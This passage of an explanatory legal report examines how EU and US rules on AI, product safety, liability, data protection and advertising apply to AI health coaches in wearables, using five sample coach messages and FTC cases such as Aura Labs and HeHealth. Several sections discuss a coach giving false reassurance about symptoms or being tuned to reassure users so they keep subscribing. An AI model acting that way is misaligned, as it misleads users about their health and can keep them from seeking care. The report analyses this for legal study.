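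Under European data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the identification of a person, which a pulse reading used for a stress score normally does not do. The AI Act has no such condition, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include heartbeats and electrocardiograms among the possible sources of biometric data. A score based on pulse and heart rate variability therefore probably uses biometric data under the Act.

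It is harder to say whether stress is an emotion. Recital 18 of the Act gives happiness, sadness, anger and excitement as examples of emotions, and excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". Stress is on neither list. In everyday speech it can mean a feeling of pressure or a strain on the body, and a wrist sensor can't easily distinguish the two. Heart rate variability may fall after an argument, but it may also fall after a hard run, poor sleep or several drinks, or at the start of a cold.

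Commentators differ on what counts as emotion recognition. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* includes tools that track stress through physiological measurements. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the Commission does not include identifying that someone is sick or tired. A stress score that measures only bodily load looks more like identifying sickness or tiredness.

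The last part is purpose, which again depends heavily on how the provider presents the system. Consider three messages that could come from the same reading:

- "Your heart rate variability is low. Your body may need more recovery." This describes a physical state and should fall outside the definition.
- "Your stress is high this afternoon. Try a breathing exercise." This is the disputed case. If the company explains the score as physical strain, it has the better argument. If it sells the score as a way to understand one's feelings, it probably does not.
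- "You seem anxious today." This infers an emotion and falls within the definition.

The European Commission gives a smartwatch that monitors moods such as sadness, curiosity, happiness or boredom as an example of a high-risk system, even if only the wearer sees the result. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicted that this example would cause discussion in the wearable industry. The Commission also wants "emotions" to be read broadly and warns companies not to avoid the rule by calling an emotion an attitude. Renaming a mood score "stress" may therefore not be enough to avoid the rule.

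Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, and providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, including health and behaviour, so a wrist-worn mood monitor does profile its users.

From 2 December 2027, a high-risk mood feature will need risk management, technical documentation and a suitable level of accuracy. A company that has applied the relevant harmonised standards can assess the feature itself, while others will need a notified body to assess it. These requirements do not apply to models on the market before that date until their makers significantly change the design. A company could have to prove more about the message "you seem anxious" than about a blood pressure reading of "134/86",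 which is odd if the main concern is physical harm.

The rules are stricter at work and in education, where Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that gives staff wristbands as a perk should check whether the devices infer emotions, and should be especially careful if managers can see any of the results.

### Sorting people by their health

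Biometric categorisation, a less obvious use listed in Annex III, may cover more wellness features than emotion recognition does. It is high-risk when a system uses biometric data to infer a sensitive characteristic, such as health, and assigns people to categories on that basis. The European Commission gives the example of software that captures how patients walk, infers information about their health, and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes the provision's broad reach for health companies.

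If gait can lead to a high-risk classification, a pulse wave probably can too. A function that reads the pulse and places the user in "stage 1 hypertension", as in Message D, follows the same steps as the Commission's example. Message B is different because it gives a number and compares it with the user's own past readings, without placing the user in a predefined group. Message C comes closer to doing so, since "outside your usual range" could be one of two categories.

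This reading would make some health features high-risk even if the MDR did not cover them, partly undoing the link between the two laws. However, the system must have categorisation as its purpose, and a coach that produces a Message D by accident does not. The Act also has a narrow exception for categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The guidelines are a draft, and the Commission may not have had wellness wearables in mind. Still, a company planning to sort users into health bands should get advice on this point before December 2027.

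### The label for wellness apps

The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, is mainly about giving people and doctors access to electronic health records across the EU. It also creates a label for wellness applications, which it defines broadly enough to include software that gives people information about their health for purposes other than health care. An AI coach would normally meet this definition.

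An app must carry the label only if its manufacturer claims that it is interoperable with electronic health record systems, meaning that it can exchange data with them in the required format. A coaching app that keeps its data in the company's own cloud needs no label, and neither does one whose manufacturer chooses not to make the claim.

The label must state:

- which categories of health data the manufacturer has confirmed meet the requirements
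- which common specifications it used to show this
- how long the label is valid, which can be three years at most

The manufacturer issues the label itself, and the app or the device must display it. The Commission still has to decide the exact format. Market surveillance authorities can check whether a labelled app complies, and the manufacturer must enter the app in a public EU database. These rules start to apply on 26 March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and two years later for medical images, test results and discharge reports.

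The required statements don't cover whether an interpretation is correct. An app could send an inaccurate blood pressure estimate to a doctor's system in perfect format and carry a valid label. Message E would not affect the label. The label applies before any harm occurs, but it addresses the problem of data that can't move between systems. A buyer might easily mistake it for a sign of medical quality.

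Another part of the same regulation may eventually be more useful, because from March 2029 it will require many makers of wellness apps to provide data for approved research. Researchers could then compare wearable readings with medical records on a scale that is difficult today. This would reveal systematic errors in Message B, but only after many people had received them. It would help with Message E only if the data included the coach's replies.

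### General product safety

The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, has applied since 13 December 2024 and covers risks from consumer products that no more specific EU law addresses. Companies may sell only safe products, meaning those that present no more than minimal, acceptable risks in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The factors for judging safety include a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", so legislators clearly had software in mind.

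That makes this regulation the most promising general law for preventing harm. People will foreseeably ask a health coach about headaches, regardless of the terms of use. If the coach regularly answers with Message E, a national authority could argue that the product is unsafe and order the company to correct or withdraw it. An inaccurate Message B could also make the product unsafe if the errors are large and people rely on the figure, for instance to decide they no longer need their medication.

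Two legal obstacles could keep the general regulation from applying. First, the regulation defines a product as an "item", and it is not settled whether an app on its own is one. This matters most for a company like OpenAI, whose software reads data from other companies' devices. Second, a watch already falls under radio equipment law, which requires in general terms that it protect its users' health and safety. A maker can argue that this law governs the watch instead of the general regulation. But the drafters of the radio rules probably did not have false reassurance in mind, so the better view is that the general duty still applies to this risk.

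The practical obstacle is bigger, because nobody outside the company has to check the product before sale. Companies must report accidents in which a product causes death or serious harm to health, including illness and chronic effects. A battery burn is easy to report because the cause is obvious. If a user has a stroke three weeks after an AI coach dismissed a headache, the company will probably never hear about it, and the user's family may not know about the conversation.

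### Product liability

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. The directive lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the company was negligent. It expressly treats software as a product and covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The examples in its recitals include a health monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors.

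A company might still argue that a bad answer from its coach is information and not a defect. The recitals state that information is not a product, and the Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021 in *KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

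The newspaper is a weak comparison for an AI coach, because the horseradish advice had nothing to do with how the paper and ink worked, whereas the coach's whole function is to produce answers. Wrong answers about a user's own readings look much more like a software fault than an error in an article. But courts have not yet applied the new directive to this question, and companies will certainly cite the newspaper case.

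The claimant must also show damage, which includes death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. If an inaccurate Message B only causes the user to have a quiet day, the user has no claim. A harmful Message E could support a strong claim if the user can link the injury to the reply by showing that they would have seen a doctor if told to, and that treatment would have helped.

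The directive makes this somewhat easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and the chat logs. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can't exclude its liability in the terms of use, although a clear warning may affect how much safety a user could reasonably expect. The company can still be liable for a fault introduced by a later update if it still controls the software.

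All of this applies only after someone has been harmed. The prospect of paying injured users may persuade a company to test its coach properly, but that depends on those users recognizing what happened. The start date will also cause disputes. Someone with a watch from 2025 may receive a new coach for it in 2027. The watch falls under the old rules, but the coach is arguably a new product, or a big enough change to trigger the new rules.

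### Inferred health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's health. Companies usually need the user's explicit consent to process such data, and must assess the risks in advance if they do so on a large scale. The protection does not depend on whether a doctor collected the data or whether the product is a medical device.

The GDPR's special protection for health data also covers inferences about a person's health. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed, because they allow conclusions about the customer's health. A blood pressure estimate allows such conclusions far more directly. In a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that the special protection applies whether or not the information revealed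 is correct.

A company can therefore correctly classify its blood pressure feature as a wellness feature under device law and still be processing health data. The same is probably true of every message on the list, including Message A once the company combines sleep data with other readings to draw conclusions about the user's condition.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In principle, this covers an inaccurate Message B. But the Court held in *Nowak* (C-434/16) that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data were collected, so a company can reply that a rough figure is accurate enough for a wellness estimate. Users also can't ask for a correction unless they know the figure is wrong, and those who know because they checked it with a cuff have less need of the correction.

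Message E contains a claim about the user's health, so the accuracy rule applies to it too. But correcting the stored text does little good once the user has decided not to see a doctor. The consent and risk assessment come before harm, and a conscientious company could use the assessment to examine what happens when its coach is wrong. At that stage, however, the law focuses mainly on how the processing affects people's rights and freedoms, and many companies will take that to mean privacy and security.

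### The five messages outside the MDR

The table assumes that the feature is not a medical device, an assumption that is doubtful for most versions of Messages B and E.

| Law | Inaccurate Message B | Harmful Message E | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | No | No | Before sale |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | Only tells the user that an AI wrote it | Before harm |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | No | Only with a manipulative or deceptive technique | Before or after |
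| Wellness-app label | No | No | Before sale |
| General product safety | Possibly, if the error endangers health | Probably, if the coach does it regularly | Both, but no outside check before sale |
| Product liability | Only if it leads to injury | Yes, if the user can prove the link | After |
| GDPR | In principle | In principle, but too late to help | Consent before, correction after |

Message A raises no difficulty beyond data protection, which is sensible for advice to go to bed earlier. Message C is unlikely to injure anyone by sending them to a doctor. The risk is that it never reaches users whose usual range is already unhealthy. Product safety law could in theory cover this failure, but an authority would first have to notice that the messages were missing.

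If the Commission keeps its broad view of biometric categorisation, Message D would be the most exposed of the five to the Annex III rules from December 2027, because it places the user in a named stage of a disease. Message E is the most dangerous of the five, but the Annex III entries on biometric categorisation and emotion recognition don't cover it, because it places the user in no category and infers no emotion. Outside device law, the main protection against Message E is an investigation if a product safety authority happens to notice it, or a court case after someone has been hurt.

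## Checking advertising claims and legal liability

A wellness feature that falls outside device law still has to comply with advertising law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC applies the ban to medical devices, vitamin pills and sleep apps. A maker whose feature fits the FDA's general wellness policy therefore gets no special protection against FTC enforcement. But the FTC doesn't approve products or advertisements in advance, so it usually acts after people have paid.

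The FDA looks mainly at what the maker intends, while FTC staff look at what reasonable consumers understand. The staff explain this approach in the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which covers health apps and diagnostic tests as well as supplements. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but it draws on more than 200 cases that the agency has settled or won since 1998.

### How the FTC judges a health claim

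FTC staff first identify every claim an advertisement conveys, express or implied. They consider the "net impression" of the words, product name, charts and pictures together. In one of their examples, a supplement called "Cold Away" is advertised only as boosting the immune system and keeping the nose and throat healthy in winter. Staff conclude that buyers will probably think it prevents colds, so the company needs evidence that it does. Similarly, a wristband advertisement showing a worried man, a blood pressure chart and a doctor's waiting room could imply a claim about hypertension.

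If reasonable people could understand an advertisement in two ways, the company needs evidence for both. It is also responsible for a misleading claim that only a "significant minority" of consumers take from it. According to King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, the FTC has accepted 10% to 22% of consumers as a significant minority. Suppose 400 people in a survey see an advertisement for a blood pressure feature, and 60 of them conclude that the feature can detect hypertension. That is 15%, so the company may have to prove that the feature detects hypertension, even though the other 340 people understood the advertisement correctly.

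The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC rarely has difficulty showing this because, under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

Finally, the company must have had adequate evidence for a claim before advertising it, and a later study doesn't excuse the earlier claim. For health claims, the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified people conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Under the FTC's guidance, claims of a health benefit generally need support from randomized controlled trials in humans, according to the law firm Hunton.

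Some advertising lawyers object that the FTC is using guidance to impose a standard that courts have rejected, though the agency has since become somewhat more flexible. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* describes a $150,000 settlement over weight-loss claims, the first such health case under the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and notes that the order's evidence requirement is less prescriptive. Companies still need real evidence but have more room to argue about what kind.

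### Why "not medical advice" rarely helps

A disclaimer counts as part of the advertisement, and it works only if it changes what people understand. FTC staff say it must be easy to notice and understand, and nothing else in the advertisement may contradict it. An online disclaimer should be unavoidable, so a link to the terms of use is not enough. If a significant minority of people still take away the misleading claim, the company must change or drop the claim.

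One of the staff's examples is close to wearables. A company has good evidence that its nasal strips reduce the sound of snoring, but none that they treat sleep apnoea, a dangerous condition of which snoring is a main symptom, so it must say that the strips are not for sleep apnoea. A sentence right next to the snoring claim, in type of the same size, would probably be enough, but fine print at the bottom of the page would not.

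The disclaimer "not medical advice" is also weak because it describes only the legal status of the text. Readers don't learn from it that a blood pressure figure may be off by 15 points, or that the coach cannot assess a headache. If the rest of the advertisement promises answers about their health, many will dismiss the disclaimer as legal boilerplate. Google is more specific when it states in a footnote that Blood Pressure Trends is not a prescreener. Whether that is enough depends on what buyers believe after reading the footnote together with Google's warning about unnoticed high blood pressure.

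FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" too vague to qualify a claim with weak evidence, but the FDA requires nearly the same words when a wellness product mentions a chronic disease. A company can therefore use the FDA's exact wording and still have to show the FTC evidence that the benefit is real.

Under section 15 of the FTC Act, an advertisement is also misleading if it omits facts that matter given how people customarily use the product. If users customarily ask a coach about symptoms, the company should tell them plainly before they subscribe that the coach cannot rule out any medical condition.

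### The app that replaced a cuff with a phone

The closest precedent for a cuffless blood pressure feature is Instant Blood Pressure, a phone app from 2014. Aura Labs sold it for $3.99 or $4.99 with the line "No cuff required", as the FTC recounts on its business blog. Users entered their sex, age, height and weight, then put a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone against the chest. The app took in more than $600,000 in the year to June 2015, according to MedCity News (2016).

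Timothy Plante and colleagues at Johns Hopkins tested the app on 85 adults and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016. Compared with a validated monitor, its systolic (upper) reading was off by an average of 12.4 points and its diastolic (lower) reading by 10.1. More importantly, the app read too high in people with low blood pressure and too low in people with high blood pressure. Nearly four in five people with blood pressure in the hypertensive range got a reading below that range.

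Software that relies heavily on age, sex and weight would produce this pattern, since it would give most people a figure typical of others like them. That figure is roughly right for the average user but wrong for those who most need an accurate one, so the average error is a poor measure of false reassurance.

The FTC charged that Aura deceived consumers by claiming its app was as accurate as a cuff. In its complaint, quoted in Manatt's *FTC Pressure Mounts, App Maker Settles*, the agency cited "clinically and statistically significant deviations" from cuff readings. It also alleged that the founder, Ryan Archdeacon, gave the app a five-star review without disclosing who he was. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2016) ended the case. Aura may not repeat such accuracy claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence, and it accepted ten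 years of reporting and compliance duties, according to Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The judgment was for $595,945.27, but the court suspended it because the defendants could not pay.

Consumerist's *Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger Will Not Measure Your Blood* (2016) reports that the FTC, when asked why similar apps were still on sale, said that its resources were limited and that it had picked one of the top-grossing health apps. Sellers described some of the remaining apps as being for pranks or entertainment. The app the FTC picked had been off Apple's store for over a year by the time of the order, so the case did little for the people who had already trusted its readings.

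Two other cases from the same period show what the FTC expects of different claims. In January 2016, the FTC alleged that Lumos Labs lacked the science to support its claims that its Lumosity brain games would improve performance at work and school and delay memory loss with age. Lumos paid $2 million of a $50 million judgment, and the court suspended the rest because of the company's finances. Users may well have improved at the games, but Lumos had advertised benefits beyond the games, which have to be measured separately.

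Breathometer sold breath-alcohol sensors that connected to a phone and advertised them as accurate enough to help people decide whether to drive. In January 2017 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate tests and had learned by late 2014 that one model regularly understated alcohol levels, yet let customers keep relying on it. Breathometer had to offer refunds on sales of $5.1 million and stop making accuracy claims without rigorous testing. The maker of an AI coach would be in a similar position if its logs showed that the coach regularly gave false reassurance, since both products endanger users by wrongly telling them they are fine.

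### Cases about AI accuracy

In 2024 the FTC examined Calmara, an AI app from HeHealth that analysed photographs of a partner's penis for signs of sexually transmitted infections. The app told users directly "Clear!" or "Hold!!!", with a disclaimer that the person was not necessarily free of all infections, according to The 19th (2024). In a closing letter, the FTC listed claims that the app was up to 94.4% accurate for more than ten conditions and gave "clear, science-backed answers".

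HeHealth's evidence was poor. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the company had trained and tested the model partly on photographs of people who had never taken a diagnostic test, so nobody knew whether they were infected. The test set was small, and the model could recognize only visible marks, although many infections cause none. Four of the study's five authors worked for the company or were its paid consultants. HeHealth agreed to shut down the app, delete customers' data and refund US buyers whose purchases it had not fulfilled. The matter ended without a court case or a fine.

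Google also advertises "science-backed" answers from its coach. It may have much better evidence than HeHealth did, and the phrase alone doesn't make an advertisement deceptive. But the FTC could ask Google which answers the science supports and how anyone tested them.

The agency's other AI cases mostly lie outside health, though they turn on similar questions.

| Company and product | The FTC's objection | Outcome |
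|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, a "robot lawyer" | No testing of whether its work matched a human lawyer's | 2025 order; $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | Claimed 98% accuracy; a test on general text found 53% | 2025 order to stop unsupported accuracy claims; no payment |
| Air AI, a sales agent sold to small businesses | False claims about earnings and refunds | 2026 proposed order; $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000 |
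| Rytr, a writing tool | Subscribers could use it to write fake reviews | 2024 order; withdrawn in December 2025 |

A wearable company could easily repeat Workado's mistake. Workado developed its detector on academic writing and then advertised it for text of all kinds. A blood pressure model tested mainly on healthy adults under 50 would have the same problem if its maker sold it to everyone. In the Air AI case, the FTC suspended most of the judgment because the operators could not pay, as it had in the Aura case ten years earlier.

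Withdrawing the Rytr order did not weaken the rule on accuracy claims. The FTC had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. It set the order aside because it found that the complaint did not establish a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. America's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders for such burdens, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The FTC added that it would still act against companies that deceive people about what their generative AI can do.

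### The FTC's position in late 2026

The FTC has kept bringing cases about AI marketing, including three between April 2025 and February 2026, by DLA Piper's (2026) count. In health, the FTC has pursued older kinds of products. An order against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, requires the company and its two principals to pay $750,000 (FTC, 2026). The FTC appears to have brought no public case yet over the output of a wearable's AI coach.

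In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new theory in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under this theory, consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that deliberately steers its system towards an undisclosed objective is probably deceiving its customers. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal mainly as a response to ideological bias and to state AI laws such as Colorado's. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the commission does not seem to have adopted a final version.

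The theory mostly doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", which are false statements caused by language models' technical limits. A coach that writes Message E by mistake would therefore probably not violate this policy, but one that the company tuned to reassure people so they would keep subscribing probably would, because commercial motives can also count as undisclosed objectives.

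The proposal could also create a problem for companies that follow the FDA's wellness policy. A company that tells its coach not to name diseases, in order to keep its wellness status, is changing the answers for legal reasons that users don't know about, which counts as steering if the proposal is read literally. The FTC was probably not thinking of this case, and a clear notice would largely solve it, for example "This coach does not discuss diseases, even when your readings may point to one." The law firm Steptoe warns that general disclaimers are unlikely to be enough. It also reports that the commission cites an AI developer's figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, which makes "Check responses for accuracy" a weak safeguard.

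Critics question whether the FTC can police AI outputs at all. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), object on First Amendment grounds and dispute the agency's authority. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that "steering" is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the court has protected for video games and social media feeds. But the same article approves of the DoNotPay and Workado cases, so even a strong opponent of the new theory accepts that a company must be able to prove what it advertises about its AI.

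It has become harder for the FTC to get money from offenders. The agency sued Aura under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that this section does not allow courts to award money. The FTC can instead seek civil penalties from a company it has formally warned about unsupported claims, as it warned HeHealth. It can also first bring a case before its own in-house judge, but Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has vacated an order issued through that process in a false advertising case. Companies can appeal FTC orders in any circuit where they do business, so most national sellers of wearables could choose that court.

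### Is a message to a paying user an advertisement?

All these cases concern what companies said to sell a product. Message E reaches someone who has already bought the product, and it doesn't try to sell anything. Nobody has settled whether the FTC can treat such a message as a deceptive claim.

FTC staff define advertising broadly, to include digital content that increases interest in a product or demand for it. Some messages inside an app clearly fit this definition, such as a free trial offer or a monthly report, sent just before the renewal date, that attributes better sleep to the subscription. A reply about headaches hardly fits, unless every useful answer counts as marketing because it encourages people to renew.

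The FTC Act covers deceptive practices as well as advertisements. If a garage charges for a brake inspection and wrongly tells the customer that the brakes are sound, it has made a false statement about the service the customer paid for, even though the statement is not an advertisement. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. By this reasoning, a blood pressure reading of "134/86" is a company's statement about what its product found, and the company should be able to support it. The argument is good for prewritten templates. It is weaker for a language model's replies, because no company could hold evidence for each sentence in advance, and a rule that made every error deceptive would also cover weather apps and satnavs.

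A wrong message could instead count as a product defect, but American courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A wristband reading looks more like a chart than a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. But defect claims usually require a physical injury, so they rarely cover wrong messages that have not yet hurt anyone.

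If the message is neither, the FTC could still call the company's conduct unfair. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Users can't easily avoid an error they have no way of noticing. But the agency would need evidence of serious harm on a meaningful scale, and after the Rytr decision it may hesitate to bring a case based on what software could do.

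The FTC's easiest approach is to use the coach's messages as evidence about the company's advertising. If a company promises reliable answers about health and a fair sample shows that its coach often dismisses symptoms without good reason, the promise is false. The agency then doesn't need to decide whether any single reply is an advertisement. This works only if the company made such a promise, so it might not reach a company that advertises modestly but whose coach gives reckless replies.

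### The evidence behind two slogans

If a company advertises a wristband with "tracks sleep trends" and "insights that improve your recovery", the second claim needs far more evidence than the first, though the two sound equally mild.

"Tracks sleep trends" is a claim about measurement. Buyers will probably understand that the band can tell whether they are sleeping more or less than before. To support the claim, the company should have:

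- a comparison with sleep laboratory recordings or another accepted reference, in people of the ages and sleeping habits it sells to, including poor sleepers
- several nights of data from each person, because a trend concerns changes within one person
- an estimate of the smallest change the band can reliably detect
- results for the sensor and software version on sale

A constant error matters little here, because the trend is still correct if the band always adds 40 minutes. Random error matters more. Suppose the error varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The error in a seven-night average is then 30/√7, or about 11 minutes, and the error in the difference between two such averages is about 16 minutes. Changes of less than about half an hour from one week to the next could therefore be noise, and the app shouldn't present them as a trend. Errors that grow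 as people sleep worse are more serious, because they hide the changes that users want to see.

"Insights that improve your recovery" is a claim about cause and effect. It means that people who receive the insights recover better than they otherwise would have. An accurate sensor doesn't prove this, and neither does a survey of satisfied customers. The company should have:

- a definition of recovery that matches what buyers understand by it, such as muscle soreness or performance the next day, and not only the company's own recovery score
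- a randomized trial in which everyone wears the band but only half receive the insights
- enough participants to detect a realistic benefit, and enough time for the novelty to wear off
- an outcome chosen before the trial, with all results reported
- participants like the people in the advertisement, so that a trial on college athletes does not support a claim to office workers
- evidence that the coach now on sale gives substantially the same advice as the one in the trial

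A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs 16/d² participants in each group, where d is the expected benefit divided by the typical spread between people. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For a small benefit of d = 0.2, which is plausible for written advice, the company needs about 400 people in each group. With 32 people split into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only an effect of d = 1 or larger, which would be unusually large for a few sentences of advice on a phone.

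According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC recently objected to a 32-participant study that TruHeight relied on for its growth claims. The agency considered the study too small, too short, and not properly randomized or controlled for sleep and nutrition.

The company could also change the slogan to "See how your sleep and training vary together," which would need much less evidence because it claims only to provide information and leaves users to judge whether it helps them. But if the picture beside it shows an athlete winning a race after following the coach's advice, the net impression may still be that the insights improve recovery.

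### Suits by buyers and by states

Buyers can sue under state consumer protection and warranty laws without waiting for the FTC to act. They have sued Fitbit at least twice over accuracy. In *Brickman v. Fitbit*, filed in 2015, customers said they had paid extra for sleep tracking although the devices measured only movement and overstated sleep. The court refused to decide the case for Fitbit before trial, and the company eventually settled. In *McLellan v. Fitbit*, filed in 2016, customers complained that heart rate readings were badly wrong during hard exercise, despite the slogan "Every Beat Counts". In 2017, a judge sent most of their claims to individual arbitration because the customers had accepted an arbitration clause when they set up their devices.

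Another buyer sued Apple in 2022, alleging that its watch measured blood oxygen less accurately on darker skin. The complaint relied largely on general research on oximeters, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2023. None of these suits produced a ruling on how accurate a wearable has to be. Arbitration keeps most complaints small and private, and a wrong reading rarely costs one buyer enough to justify hiring an expert.

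State attorneys general don't have to go through arbitration. In 2017 New York settled with the makers of three phone apps. The makers of Cardiio and Runtastic claimed their apps measured heart rate accurately after exercise, and the maker of My Baby's Beat claimed its app let parents hear a fetal heartbeat. New York said the companies had not tested these claims properly. They paid a total of $30,000, changed their advertising and agreed to state prominently that the apps were not medical devices.

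In September 2024, Texas reached the first state settlement over the accuracy of generative AI in health care. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The attorney general thought this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. Advertising the same rate for a consumer AI coach would raise the same question about accuracy. Even if a test of 3,000 replies found no severe hallucinations, it would be about a hundred times too small to support the claim.

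### Data breaches and European consumer law

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps outside ordinary medical privacy law. Companies must notify users, the FTC and, in larger cases, the media if someone obtains users' identifiable health data without authorization. Sharing data without the user's permission counts as a breach, even without a hack. When the FTC revised the rule in 2024, it explained that health data include health information inferred from other data, so a blood pressure estimate of 134/86 can be covered whether or not it is correct. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) withdrew an older statement on the subject but left the rule in place. The agency also uses its general powers against unauthorized sharing. Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* that the agency sued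 the telehealth company Hims & Hers in July 2026 for allegedly sharing patients' health data with advertisers. The company calls the claims "baseless". Neither the rule nor these privacy claims test whether an interpretation is accurate.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) prohibits much of what the FTC Act prohibits in the United States. It bans false or misleading information about a product's benefits, risks or expected results if this is likely to change an average consumer's "transactional decision". National authorities and courts can require a company to prove its factual claims. The directive can also apply to messages inside an app, because it covers conduct after the sale and counts a decision to keep or cancel a product as transactional. A false message that persuades someone to renew a subscription could therefore violate it. It is less clear that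 the directive covers Message E, since a decision not to see a doctor is not obviously a decision about the wearable, although the Court of Justice has read "transactional decision" broadly. National authorities enforce the directive, so how actively it is enforced may vary by country.

### The five messages under advertising law

Message A needs only the evidence required to support the claim "tracks sleep trends". A 50-minute shortfall on a single night may be within a poor sensor's error, but saying that an earlier bedtime "may help" is unlikely to mislead anyone in a way that matters.

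Message B is the easiest of the five for the FTC to challenge, because "134/86" can be checked against a cuff. The company should have validation data before it displays the figure, and certainly before it puts a screenshot in an advertisement. Labeling the figure "estimated" helps a little, but the user still doesn't know whether it is usually within 3 points or 20. After Aura, no company can claim it didn't know that this difference matters.

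The risk with Message C comes from its advertising. A company that promises early warning implies that people with a problem will usually get the notice, so it needs to know how often they don't. If it promises only to report changes from the user's own range, it needs much less evidence.

If the coach regularly gave answers like Message D, it would contradict any statement that it does not diagnose, and the statement would not protect the company. The FTC could ask for evidence that the readings can identify stage 1 hypertension, which a wellness maker is unlikely to have. A single answer like Message D is closer to the technical error that the commission says it would generally leave alone.

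The case against Message E depends on what the company promised and what it knew. The FTC would have a reasonable deception case if the company invited users to ask about anything and its logs were full of dismissed symptoms. If the company promised little and never checked its logs, the agency would have to argue unfairness and find people who were harmed because they believed the coach.

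## Checking whether the interpretations are right and what harm they do

Message B gives a user a blood pressure reading of 134/86 and advises them to take it easy. The number may be wrong. Even if it is right, the advice may not follow from it, since one mildly raised reading is no reason to rest, and doctors usually recommend exercise to people with high blood pressure. Even a correct number with sensible advice may leave the user worse off, for instance by causing a day of worry. Researchers can check the number against a cuff in a laboratory, and clinicians can judge the text, but only a study that follows users can show whether the message helped them.

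Researchers have studied the numbers these devices report far more than the AI-generated text that interprets them or the effects of that text. Much of the best evidence covers functions that regulators reviewed as medical devices, because the makers had to produce it for the review.

### Blood pressure without a cuff

The usual accuracy standard for blood pressure monitors dates from 2018. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* explains that testers must compare the device with a cuff in at least 85 people. The average error should stay within 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit of blood pressure), with a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors scatter. It matters more than the average for a single user, because a watch that showed everybody the same typical reading could have an average error close to zero.

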